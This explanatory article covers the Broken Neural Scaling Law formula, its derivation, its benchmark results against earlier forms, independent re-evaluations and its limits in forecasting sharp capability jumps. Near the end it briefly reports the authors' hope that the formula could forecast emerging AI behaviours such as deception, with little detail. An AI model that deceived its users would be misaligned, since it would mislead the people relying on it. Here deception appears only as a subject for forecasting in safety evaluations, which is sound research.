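# Kshitij Gupta and Broken Neural Scaling Laws for forecasting AI capabilities

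## Kshitij Gupta's research and the broken neural scaling law formula

Kshitij Gupta is a machine-learning researcher who published between 2022 and 2024 from Mila, an artificial intelligence institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal. Gupta is the second author listed on *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), after Ethan Caballero and before Irina Rish and David Krueger. The paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2023, proposes a formula for predicting how a neural network's performance will change as its developers give it more data, parameters or computing power.

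Gupta also co-wrote *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) and *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), which deal with updating a language model on new data instead of training it again from scratch. Gupta shares first authorship of both with Benjamin Thérien and Adam Ibrahim, and is listed first on the earlier paper by coin flip and third on the later one by random draw. The affiliations on the later paper are still Mila and the Université de Montréal. Gupta is also second author, after Aniket Didolkar, of *Temporal Latent Bottleneck* (2022), a network design for long sequences with Yoshua Bengio among its co-authors, and eighth of nine authors on *ARB* (2023), a test of advanced reasoning whose first author is Tomohiro Sawada. The *Kshitij Gupta* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, mixes papers by several researchers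 with that name, but Mila's *Kshitij Gupta* page links the scaling-law paper, the 2023 updating paper and *Temporal Latent Bottleneck* to one person.

### Scaling laws, power laws and logarithmic axes

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to a quantity its developers are increasing, usually the size of the training dataset, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or the compute (the amount of calculation that training takes). People want such formulas because large training runs are expensive and the largest have not happened yet. Caballero and colleagues point out that a method that performs best among small models often does worse among large ones, so ranking small models is not enough to predict which method will be best at scale. Researchers instead train a series of small models, record how performance changes from one to the next,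 fit a curve to those points, and extrapolate it to a scale beyond any they used. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, list more modest uses for the same procedure, such as working out how many examples a medical study needs.

The simplest curve that often works is a power law:

y = b x^(−c)

Here x is the quantity being increased and y is some measure of error. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. If b = 10 and c = 0.1, every tenfold increase in x multiplies y by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, whether the increase is from ten examples to a hundred or from a million to ten million. Halving y requires 2^10, or 1,024, times as much x.

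On ordinary axes a power law drops steeply and then flattens, and it is hard to judge by eye where it is heading. Researchers therefore plot it on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Taking logarithms of both sides shows why this helps:

log y = log b − c log x

This is the equation of a straight line with slope −c. If the small models' results lie on such a line, researchers can forecast the large model's result by extending it. Theory seldom supplies b and c for a modern network, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note, so researchers have to estimate them from measurements.

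How well straight-line extrapolation on a log-log plot works depends on what y measures. Upstream performance is performance on the training task itself, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Upstream error typically falls as a power law, though not always. Downstream performance is the trained model's performance on other tasks, and it is less regular. It may hardly change over a long range of scales and then improve quickly, or get worse before it gets better. The best-known reversal is double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as scale increases.

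### Four earlier forms and what they leave out

Before the broken neural scaling law, researchers used a handful of formulas for these curves. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues label them M1 to M4, where M4 is their own, and Caballero and colleagues use the same labels in their comparison. In M1 to M3, b is the exponent, which is negative when error is falling.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | ax^b | ax^b + c | a(x^(−1) + d)^(−b) + c |
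| First derivative | abx^(b−1) | same as M1 | abx^(b−1)(1 + dx)^(−b−1) |
| Second derivative | ab(b−1)x^(b−2) | same as M1 | abx^(b−2)(1 + dx)^(−b−2)(b − 1 − 2dx) |

M1 is a plain power law. It implies that enough data would drive the error to zero, which cannot be right if some test labels are wrong or the task contains real randomness. M2 adds a floor, c, below which the error cannot fall. Caballero and colleagues trace M2 to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues that related test error to training set size.

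M3 adds a bend at one end of the curve. Caballero and colleagues give two different functions for M3. The one in the table starts as a power law and then levels off. The other, a(x + d)^b + c, starts on a plateau, where the model does no better than guessing, and becomes a power law once x is much larger than d. The argument that follows holds for both.

A smooth curve can turn from falling to rising only where its first derivative, which is its slope on linear axes, passes through zero. Because x is a dataset size or a parameter count, it is always positive, and so is any power of it. The first derivatives of M1 and M2 therefore never reach zero. Neither does that of M3, because 1 + dx is also positive. So if a curve has one of these three forms and starts out falling, it never turns upward.

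A curve changes the direction in which it bends at an inflection point, so its second derivative must change sign there. For M1 and M2 with a negative exponent, b and b − 1 are both negative, so their product is positive and the second derivative always has the same sign as a. In M3, the only factor that could change sign is b − 1 − 2dx. It is always negative when b is negative and d is zero or more, so M3's second derivative never changes sign either.

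In practical terms, M1 to M3 describe diminishing returns from the very first example. On linear axes the fastest improvement comes at the start and every later step brings less. A task on which the error barely moves, then drops, then levels off has an inflection point, and none of the three can follow it. (Some of them do have inflection points on log-log axes, which is a different matter and can mislead someone who only ever looks at log-log plots.)

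Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 with slow starts in mind. Their illustration is a simple classifier trained on artificial data: points on a sphere in 100 dimensions, with one label in five flipped at random. With few examples the classifier does little better than guess. Then it improves quickly, and only after that does its error, measured above the unavoidable 20%, settle into a power law. M2 extrapolated well only after they had discarded all the points from before the power-law stretch. M4 worked with those points included. Its formula is

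(y − ε∞) / (ε₀ − y)^α = βx^c

where ε₀ is the error of random guessing, ε∞ is the floor and c is negative. Setting α to zero makes the denominator 1 and gives back M2. Larger values of α bend the start of the curve towards the guessing level.

M4 can have an inflection point. One of the examples in Caballero and colleagues sets α = 1, β = 1, c = −2, ε₀ = 3/4 and ε∞ = 1/4, and in that case the equation can be solved for y:

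y = 1/4 + 1 / (2(1 + x²))

The error starts at 3/4, falls slowly at first, falls fastest at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), where y is 5/8, and then levels off towards 1/4. No choice of constants makes M4 produce a curve that falls and then rises again. Such a curve would pass through some values of y at two different values of x, but rearranging M4's formula gives exactly one x for each y. Therefore, none of the four forms can model double descent.

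### The formula and its constants

Caballero and colleagues call their own form a broken neural scaling law, or BNSL. It joins several power laws smoothly into one curve:

y = a + (b x^(−c₀)) × ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means that the factors from i = 1 to n are multiplied together. If you subtract a and plot the curve on log-log axes, it looks like a chain of nearly straight segments. A break is the region where the curve passes from one segment to the next, and n is the number of breaks, so there are n + 1 segments.

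The constant a is the value that y approaches as x grows without limit, if the last segment slopes downward. It is a floor when y is an error and can be a ceiling when y is a score where higher is better. The constant b is no longer an exponent and sets the height of the curve on log-log axes. The exponent of the first segment is c₀, now with its minus sign written out. If the curve starts flat because the model is guessing at random, c₀ is zero and b is the error from random guessing minus a.

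Each break adds three constants. The first, dᵢ, is the break's position on the horizontal axis. The second, cᵢ, is the change in slope across the break, and a positive value makes the curve fall more steeply. The third, fᵢ, sets how sharp the break is. A small value gives an abrupt corner, while a large one gives a bend so wide that the neighbouring segments are no longer very straight.

With n breaks, the formula has 3n + 3 constants to estimate from data: a, b and c₀, plus three for each break. With no breaks, it is the same as M2, but written with different letters.

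The way the slopes add up is easiest to see with a set to zero and logarithms taken, as Caballero and colleagues do in their appendix:

log y = log b − c₀ log x − Σᵢ cᵢfᵢ log(1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))

Consider the term for a single break. When x is far below dᵢ, the ratio x/dᵢ is small, raising it to the power 1/fᵢ makes it smaller still (for fᵢ below 1), and the logarithm is close to log 1, which is zero. The break has no effect yet. When x is far above dᵢ, the 1 inside the brackets hardly matters, and the logarithm is close to (1/fᵢ) log(x/dᵢ). Multiplying by cᵢfᵢ cancels fᵢ and leaves cᵢ log(x/dᵢ), a straight line in log x. Because the formula subtracts this term, passing the break lowers the slope by cᵢ. The first segment has slope −c₀, the second −(c₀ + c₁), and after break i the slope is

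−(c₀ + c₁ + … + cᵢ)

as long as the next break is still some way off. The cancellation also explains why fᵢ appears twice in the formula. It controls how quickly the slope changes and has no say in where the slope ends up.

Differentiating the same expression gives the slope inside the bend. Break i contributes −cᵢ · u/(1 + u) to the slope, where u = (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ). The fraction u/(1 + u) rises from 0 to 1 as x passes dᵢ and equals one half at x = dᵢ. For the fraction to go from 10% to 90%, x has to grow 81-fold when fᵢ = 1 but only by about 55% when fᵢ = 0.1.

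### A worked example

An example with one break has a = 0, b = 10, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4, d₁ = 10^6 and f₁ = 0.1. The first segment has slope −0.1 and is the power law used earlier. The second has slope −(0.1 + 0.4) = −0.5, and the corner between them is at d₁, or one million.

| x | First power law alone, 10x^(−0.1) | Factor from the break | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 3.98 | 1.00 | 3.98 |
| 10^6 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 2.44 |
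| 10^8 | 1.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

At 10^4 the term inside the brackets is 1 + (0.01)^10, which is so close to 1 that the break has almost no effect. At 10^6 the term is 2, and raising it to the power −0.04 lowers the error by just under 3%. At 10^8 it is 1 + 100^10, which gives 0.16 when raised to the same power. A forecaster who extended the first power law to 10^8 would predict an error of 1.58, more than six times the true 0.25.

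Changing f₁ to 1 and keeping everything else fixed gives 3.97, 1.90 and 0.25 at the same three points. Only the middle value changes much, because the wider bend begins well before 10^6.

The curve reverses direction when the running sum of the exponents changes sign. With f₁ back at 0.1 and c₁ at −0.3, the sum after the break is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the slope is +0.2. The error falls from 3.98 at 10^4 to 2.56 at 10^6, then rises to 6.31 at 10^8. A second break at 10^8, with a sharpness of 0.1 and c₂ = 0.5, raises the sum to 0.3, and the error falls again to about 1.58 by 10^10. This curve has the shape of double descent and requires two breaks and nine constants.

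Most of the older forms are special cases of the BNSL. M1 and M2 are BNSLs with no break. Both versions of M3 are BNSLs with one break and f₁ fixed at 1. M4 with α = 1 is a BNSL with one break that begins on a plateau, and the M4 curve given earlier has a = 1/4, b = 1/2, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 2, d₁ = 1 and f₁ = 1/2. A one-break curve that starts on a plateau and then falls has an inflection point on linear axes only if f₁ is below 1, so M3 cannot produce this inflection point.

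### Precursors

The formula is a smoothly broken power law, a form astrophysicists already commonly used, and Caballero and colleagues do not present it as new. Their paper gives the example of a 2017 article in *Nature* reporting a break in the energy spectrum of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons. They tried the form on neural networks because they saw how many physical phenomena it describes.

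There was also a precursor within machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained language models on English text and then fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on Python code. They measured how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same error without the English. This quantity followed a power law in both the number of parameters, N, and the amount of Python used for fine-tuning. They then substituted it for dataset size in an existing scaling law for models trained from scratch. With the amount of Python held fixed, the result has the form

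L ≈ (A N^(−p) + B N^(−β))^q

where L is the error and A, B, p, β and q are constants. For small models the first term dominates and the log-log slope is −pq. For large models, which are short of Python relative to their size, the second term takes over and the slope is −βq, which is shallower. This matches what Hernandez and colleagues saw in their experiments. With little Python to learn from, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while models that had first read English went on improving at a reduced rate. Adding a floor to the five constants makes six, and the equation is then equivalent to a BNSL with one break.

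Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this and explain how their work differs. They say the 2021 equation arose only in fine-tuning and has a break only in the number of parameters, whereas they also study breaks in dataset size, compute, training steps and other quantities. Hernandez and colleagues mentioned the equation in passing and did not fit it to any data. They derived it by combining two other laws, did not recognise it as a smoothly broken power law or remark on its advantages, and did not consider curves with several breaks. The claim about parameters is slightly too strong, because the same equation also bends from a power law to a plateau when N is fixed and the amount of Python varies. The other differences hold, and the important ones are that Caballero and colleagues fit their equation to data and extend it to any number of breaks.

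*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler formula than a BNSL, fitting language-model error with a floor plus the sum of two power laws of compute. It cites Caballero and colleagues for the need to use more than one power law. With positive coefficients, such a sum can only bend towards the shallower of its two slopes, whereas a BNSL can bend either way and so can also describe a task on which progress speeds up.

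With enough breaks, a BNSL can fit any smooth curve in one variable, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, so a close fit to the existing points is weak evidence that the formula is right. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that this is a problem even for M2, which has only three constants. They trained an image model on up to 500 million examples and fitted M2 with exponents ranging from −0.24 to −0.40. The curves were almost identical over the fitted points, where −0.24 fitted best, but −0.40 gave better predictions between one and two billion examples. An ordinary fit does not reveal this problem. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) classes BNSL with M1 to M4 as a method of point estimation, which returns a single curve with no range of uncertainty around it. A BNSL with one break has six constants, which leaves more room than M2 does for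 curves that match the small models equally well but diverge at larger scales.

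## How well the formula predicts held-out results

Because a close fit proves little, Caballero and colleagues judge BNSL on held-out points, which are results at the largest scales that they leave out of the fit and then try to predict. Their measure of error is the root mean squared log error (RMSLE):

RMSLE = √( (1/N) Σᵢ (log yᵢ − log ŷᵢ)² )

Here yᵢ is an actual result, ŷᵢ is the prediction and N is the number of held-out points. The difference between two numbers' logarithms depends only on their ratio, so an RMSLE of 0.01 means predictions are typically off by about 1%, and an RMSLE of 0.1 means they are typically off by about 10%.

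### Fitting the constants

Caballero and colleagues fit the formula mainly with non-linear least squares, which starts from a guess at the constants and adjusts them step by step to reduce the squared error. With six or more interacting constants, a poor guess can leave the procedure stuck at values that are far from the best but that no small adjustment improves. They therefore begin with a grid search, which tries many combinations of values and uses the best as the starting guess.

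Both stages of the fit minimise a squared log error, but they use log(y + 1) instead of log y for numerical stability, so the objective differs from the RMSLE that Broken Neural Scaling Laws reports. Under RMSLE, predicting 0.5 when the true value is 0.25 counts the same as predicting 0.02 when the true value is 0.01, because log y is off by 0.69 in both cases. With log(y + 1), the differences are 0.18 and 0.01. When y is an error rate, the fit therefore gives less weight to the low values at large scales, which are closest to the scales being forecast.

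Least squares is not enough to determine the number of breaks, because an extra break never makes the best possible fit worse. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the few largest fitting points, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the points set aside. These points are separate from the held-out points used for the final score. A forecaster can use the same procedure to decide whether to drop some of the smallest points. If a curve has a sharp break followed by a gentle one, a forecaster who cares only about large scales can drop the points around the sharp break and fit one break instead of two, which leaves three fewer constants to fit. Caballero and colleagues describe this as one way of choosing, and do not list the choice behind each result in their tables.

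The fitting can also be unstable. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses one-break BNSLs to describe how a language model's error falls during training, and lists three changes to the published code that made the fits more stable: fixing the parameter *a* at zero, fitting in log-log space, and starting from estimated constants instead of a grid search.

### The vision and language benchmark

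The main test uses a benchmark that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues released alongside M4. Its 72 vision series combine six image networks, four image datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Birds 200 and Caltech101) and three test settings (5, 10 or 25 examples per class). Each network trains on increasingly large subsets of a big image collection, then classifies images from one of the four datasets after seeing only those few examples. Of the 20 language series, ten come from BIG-Bench (a collection of varied language tasks), five cover text prediction and five cover translation. In all 92 series, the horizontal axis is the amount of training data.

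Alabdulmohsin and colleagues supplied the errors for M1 to M4, so the comparison does not depend on how well the BNSL authors fitted those formulas. The table gives the share of series on which each formula extrapolated best.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | BNSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision (72 series) | 2.78% | 4.17% | 9.72% | 13.89% | 69.44% |
| Language (20 series) | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

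BNSL predicted held-out results best on 50 of the vision series and 15 of the language series. The vision results vary a lot by dataset. BNSL was best on 16 of 18 series for Birds 200, 15 for ImageNet, 11 for CIFAR-100 and 8 for Caltech101.

BNSL's advantage is sometimes large. For BiT/101/3, a big residual network tested on ImageNet with ten examples per class, BNSL's RMSLE is 0.00665, against 0.0306 for M4 and 0.127 for a plain power law. In other cases the advantage is too small to mean much, as on one CIFAR-100 series where BNSL's RMSLE is 0.0475 and M3's is 0.0485.

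When BNSL does worse than another formula, the gap can also be large. On BIG-Bench's unit conversion task, with one worked example in the prompt, BNSL's RMSLE is 0.0107 and M3's is 0.00148, about one-seventh as large. Even M1 does better than BNSL there, although BNSL's error of about 1% is still a good forecast. The failures on Caltech101 matter more in practice. For one network tested with 25 examples per class, BNSL's RMSLE is 0.193, against 0.083 for M1, M2 and M3, so BNSL's predictions are off by around 20%.

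From the plots of the failed Caltech101 and BIG-Bench extrapolations, Caballero and colleagues think that the largest point used for fitting lies near or before a break, and that there are too few points for the fitting procedure to tell a real break from noise. This explanation is plausible, but they offer it after seeing the held-out results. A forecaster who has only the small-scale points may not be able to tell that a series has these problems.

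A count of wins does not show how large these failures are. Across all 72 vision series, the errors in the paper's table average about 0.032 for BNSL and 0.042 for M4. BNSL's average error is lower, but by less than 50 wins against 10 would suggest.

### Reinforcement learning and double descent

Beyond the benchmark, the paper has dozens of plots of BNSL fitted to other researchers' published results. Several concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Three show AlphaZero, a game-playing algorithm, learning Connect Four, with training compute, the number of game positions and the number of parameters on their horizontal axes. Two others show the algorithms Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) playing the simple video games StarPilot and Heist, respectively.

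Caballero and colleagues describe all five extrapolations as accurate, but they do not report errors for M1 to M4 on the same points. The plots therefore show that BNSL can handle this kind of data, but not whether a simpler formula would have done as well.

The case for BNSL is stronger on double descent, because M1 to M4 cannot turn upwards. The paper shows two examples, both of transformers (the type of network behind current language models) trained to translate. In the example with model width on the horizontal axis, the fitted points cover the whole pattern, so the fit needs two breaks and nine constants.

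Such curves may need fewer constants than that. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes of direction always seem to follow a plain sum of two power laws, one falling and one rising. The two slopes determine how sharp the turn is, so its sharpness doesn't have to be estimated separately.

### The longest extrapolations

The paper's most striking plots extrapolate far beyond the fitted range from very little data. One set uses published results for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which came in eight sizes. Caballero and colleagues fit BNSL to the seven smaller sizes and predict the largest, which is more than ten times bigger than the next largest. The fit has six constants to estimate, so seven points leave almost nothing to check it against. They say that they show examples in which seven points were enough, and that results on many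 other tasks were so noisy that an accurate forecast would need considerably more. Because they picked examples that worked, the plots don't show how often the method would succeed on a new task.

Another plot shows how well a model answers questions about long documents as the length of text it can read increases. It has four points, and at least one is held out, which leaves at most three for fitting. A one-break curve has four constants even if it starts at the level of random guessing, which removes two. Many different one-break curves would therefore pass exactly through three points and then diverge, unless Caballero and colleagues fixed some of the constants beforehand. Their description of the fitting procedure does not mention doing so.

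Caballero and colleagues' boldest claim is that BNSL extrapolates accurately over a more than 100,000-fold increase in training compute. They fit it to small training runs from a plot in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 and predict a single number, GPT-4's error on OpenAI's internal code, measured in bits per word. However, OpenAI drew that plot to show that it had predicted the same number with M2, a power law with a floor and three constants. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, using runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The BNSL fit uses smaller runs and so extrapolates further, but Caballero and colleagues made it after the result was public. Since M2 already describes this curve well, predicting one point on it is no evidence that adding breaks improves a forecast.

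The risk in all these cases is overfitting, or matching the noise in a few points. Caballero and colleagues accept that a small number of points may not be enough, and note that collecting more is expensive, which would favour organisations with more compute. In *Scaling laws literature review* (2023), Villalobos of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judged M4 and BNSL the best options for modelling how a curve enters and leaves its power-law region, but pointed out that BNSL has significantly more parameters. The review surveyed dozens of papers and did not run a new comparison.

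### A re-run of the benchmark

The most detailed outside check is in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, by Dongwoo Lee and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the BNSL paper. They ran BNSL on the same 92 series and on three other collections. The BNSL authors gave them code, but it did not show how to choose the number of breaks or which early points to drop. They asked for clarification and got no reply, so they worked out a procedure from the description in the BNSL paper.

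The table compares the average RMSLE on the vision series. The original BNSL column averages the errors published in 2022.

| | M4 | BNSL, original | BNSL, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.012 |
| Birds 200 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.035 |
| Caltech101 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.091 |
| All 72 series | 0.042 | 0.032 | 0.041 |

M4's averages are the same in both papers, so the difference comes entirely from how each team fitted BNSL. In the re-run, BNSL is still ahead of M4 on ImageNet and Birds 200, but its overall lead has almost disappeared. On language tasks, BNSL has lower error than M4 on translation (0.0184 against 0.0208) but higher error on text prediction (0.0016 against 0.0009) and BIG-Bench (0.0164 against 0.0123).

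Lee and colleagues tried four procedures, which differed in how many points they set aside for validation and whether they dropped early points. The average error ranged from 0.041 to 0.058 on the vision series and from 0.038 to 0.099 on a collection of double-descent curves. BNSL may well achieve the 2022 figures when its authors apply it, but someone working from the paper alone should probably expect errors closer to those in the re-run.

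The largest of the new collections has 192 curves showing how language models' error falls as they process more text. BNSL did worst of the five formulas on these curves, with an RMSLE of 0.100 against 0.041 for M4. On 16 double-descent curves it did best, with 0.047 against 0.091 for M4 and at least 0.114 for M1 to M3. So BNSL's flexibility helps when a curve has a shape that the simpler formulas cannot produce, but makes its predictions less accurate on some ordinary curves.

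Lee and colleagues' own method replaces the formula with a transformer. They generate 1.6 million artificial scaling curves by joining pieces of M3 and M4 at random breaks, with some pieces sloping upwards, and train the transformer to predict a range of likely values for the rest of a curve from its beginning. Its RMSLE was 0.028 on the vision series, 0.027 on the 192 language-model curves and 0.034 on double descent, lower than BNSL's each time. Part of the advantage on double descent comes from assuming that every rise in error eventually turns into a fall, as it does in the artificial curves. A BNSL whose last fitted segment slopes upwards predicts that the error will rise for ever. Lee and colleagues adjusted their artificial curves by hand to look like real ones. The original BNSL average on vision, 0.032, is close to their 0.028.

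### BNSL as a baseline in later papers

Other researchers have since compared BNSL with formulas of their own, and its results have been mixed. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They fitted a one-break BNSL and a much simpler formula to the smaller runs, then predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The simpler formula is

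−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are the only constants.

BNSL matched the fitting points more closely than the two-constant formula did, but it predicted the larger runs slightly less accurately, with an average error of 2.5 percentage points against 2.0. Each was better on six of the twelve tests. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, BNSL was off by 0.4 percentage points and the simpler formula by 2.6. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, BNSL was off by 8.1 and the simpler formula by 5.6.

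Two choices about the data helped the two-constant formula. Before fitting it, Krajewski and colleagues rescaled the multiple-choice scores to remove the effect of guessing, which they estimated from ten extra small models, and excluded runs that scored close to the guessing level. The result still weakens one argument for BNSL. Because the formula applies to the logarithm of accuracy, accuracy itself follows an S-shaped curve, so a slow start followed by rapid improvement does not by itself show that six constants are needed.

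In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues at New York University used BNSL to predict a model's accuracy on downstream tasks from its upstream error. They compared it with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and has four constants. Of their ten reported results, BNSL had the lower error on four and the logistic curve on six. Errors for both were about four times larger on unfamiliar families of models than on new runs of familiar ones. This test is harder than the task BNSL was designed for, because Hu and colleagues fitted a curve for each task to one set of models and applied it to others, whereas Caballero and colleagues fit a new curve to each series. Hu and colleagues' own neural network, which also takes the start of each new run as input, beat BNSL on nine of the ten results.

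*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) compares several formulas using a statistical criterion that penalises extra constants. A smoothly broken power law best described how error changes with the amount of data, and a power law with a floor best described how it changes with the number of parameters. This supports the idea that real curves have breaks, but the comparison tests fit and does not involve extrapolation.

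In 2026, Caballero, Krueger and Rish proposed a broader formula, the unified neural scaling law (UNSL), with Priyank Jaini of Google DeepMind but without Gupta, their co-author on BNSL. It lets several quantities vary at once, such as parameters, data and training steps, and reduces to a BNSL when only one of them changes. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas of this kind.

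In October 2026, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues at Meta and Mila, none of whom wrote either paper, tested both formulas in *RoboJEPA*. They trained models that predict what a robot's cameras will see after it moves. They fitted four formulas to models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and used them to predict the error of models with 4 billion and 8 billion. The table gives the prediction errors in thousandths.

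| | Real robot | Simulated kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| BNSL, one break | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| UNSL | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Second-order power law | 0.6 | 1.4 |

BNSL halved the error of the ordinary power law, but a second-order power law did even better with four constants instead of six. This formula's exponent changes steadily with compute, so its log-log plot is a smooth arc with no separate segments once the floor is subtracted. Zholus and colleagues chose it because it best predicted the two largest models, so testing whether it still outperforms BNSL would require a model larger than 8 billion parameters.

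## Why sharp transitions limit capability forecasts

In most of the extrapolations in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, the fitted points lie around or next to a break. Forecasting a new capability is harder because the break may lie beyond every model anyone has trained. Caballero and colleagues studied this problem with a very small model that learns to add.

### The four-digit addition experiment

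The task is to add two four-digit numbers. The model is a transformer with one block, whereas large language models have dozens. Its training sets ranged from 144 to 1,008 sums, out of tens of millions of possible ones. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so Caballero and colleagues could repeat it more than 1,000 times at each dataset size, with a different random seed each time, and average the results.

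The averaged curve has an inflection point on ordinary axes, which M1 to M3 cannot produce. The fitted BNSL changes from one power law to a much steeper one at around 415 examples. The formula extrapolated this curve accurately, but only when the fitted points included some from training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the position of the break. The largest training set had 1,008 examples, so the successful forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest training set used for fitting. The formula could extend the steep segment from data well past the break, but it did not predict that segment from earlier data.

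Caballero and colleagues ran a simulation to find out how much of the difficulty was due to noise. They treated the fitted curve as the truth, generated noiseless points from it, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and fitted the formula again. They still needed points from at least 415 examples, which is roughly at the break, even though the formula was certain to have the right form because the points came from a BNSL.

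Caballero and colleagues draw three conclusions. First, if a curve has a sharp enough break, the fitted points must reach some minimum scale before anyone can extrapolate it perfectly, no matter how many runs are repeated. Second, if another sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it. Third, once the fitted points extend well beyond a sharp break, the points from before it are often useless. The researchers give exceptions to the third conclusion, in which only one fitted point lies beyond the final break. One point cannot determine a slope, so the accurate forecasts in those cases must have drawn on the earlier points.

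### How early a break shows in the data

The earlier worked example, with b = 10, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4 and a break at d₁ = 10^6, shows where the difficulty comes from. The table shows how much the break lowers the error at each scale, compared with the first power law alone.

| x | Gradual break (f₁ = 1) | Sharp break (f₁ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 1.0% | 4 parts in 10^18 |
| 100,000 | 3.7% | 4 parts in 10^12 |
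| 500,000 | 15% | 0.004% |
| 900,000 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 2.7% |

Well before the break, the reduction is roughly c₁f₁(x/d₁)^(1/f₁). At x = 100,000, x/d₁ is 0.1. With f₁ = 1, c₁f₁ is 0.4, so the reduction is about 4%. With f₁ = 0.1, c₁f₁ is 0.04 and (x/d₁)^(1/f₁) is 10^(−10), so the reduction is about 4 × 10^(−10)%.

Suppose single runs vary by 10%. Averaging n runs divides this noise by the square root of n, so 100 runs reduce it to 1%, enough to detect a drop of 3.7%. Reducing it to 4 parts in 10^12 would take about 6 × 10^20 runs. Even at x = 500,000, halfway to the sharp break, reducing the noise to the size of the effect would take more than six million runs.

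Even without noise, values are rounded. Curve-fitting software normally keeps about 16 significant digits, so at x = 25,000 it computes exactly the same value with or without the sharp break. This rounding is probably part of why the noiseless simulation of four-digit addition needed points so close to the break.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the formula may describe each stretch of a curve well enough but cannot predict when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that it can predict a break that is gradual enough, although this requires a very large number of seeds, and conceded that it cannot predict a sharp one.

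The example supports both parts of this reply. Working out where a gradual break is centred and how steep the curve will become is much harder than detecting that the break has begun, because a small change in slope nearby and a larger one further away look almost the same at first. If c₁ is 0.8 and d₁ is two million, the gradual break lowers the error at x = 100,000 by 3.8% instead of 3.7%. With 10% noise, a forecaster would need around 12,000 runs to make the noise as small as the gap between the two curves. At x = 10^8, however, one curve gives an error of 0.25 and the other 0.07.

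### The authors' hopes and worries

Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger write in their ethics statement that their formula could help people foresee new capabilities, such as reasoning, or new behaviours, such as deception, and so "avoid unpleasant surprises". They expect it to be especially useful for safety evaluations, because earlier scaling laws predict downstream performance poorly and some measures of safety may get worse with scale before they get better.

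*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* implies that a BNSL fitted to today's models would not predict deception that appeared through a sharp break well beyond the largest existing model. The formula is more useful for forecasting how fast a behaviour will keep changing once it has begun to change.

The four also give "relatively high probability" to the idea that variants of smoothly broken power laws are perhaps the "true" form of many, and possibly all, scaling curves involving neural networks. Even if they are right, the forecasting problem would remain, because the noiseless simulation assumed this form and still failed without points near the break. Their suspicion also leads them to worry that such a general formula might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. They respond that safety researchers can also use it to predict how their own methods will scale.

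Broken Neural Scaling Laws also raises the concern that universities may forecast less accurately than large technology companies because they can afford fewer data points. The addition experiment could average a thousand runs per point because each run took under two hours on one processor, but hardly anyone could afford to train a large language model a thousand times to average out the noise. Even wealthy developers would usually have to forecast the largest models' performance from a few noisy points.

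### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The addition result bears on a dispute about emergent abilities, which seem to appear abruptly as models grow. Wei and colleagues popularized the term in a 2022 paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. By their definition, as quoted in *Emergence* (2025), an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For tasks posed in a prompt, they require that models perform at the level of random guessing up to some scale and well above it afterwards. One of their examples is arithmetic with a few worked sums in the prompt. According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), this ability appeared at about 13 billion parameters.

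Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might come from how researchers score answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores on all-or-nothing metrics such as exact match jump, while the probability the model gives each correct token (a word or piece of a word) improves smoothly and predictably.

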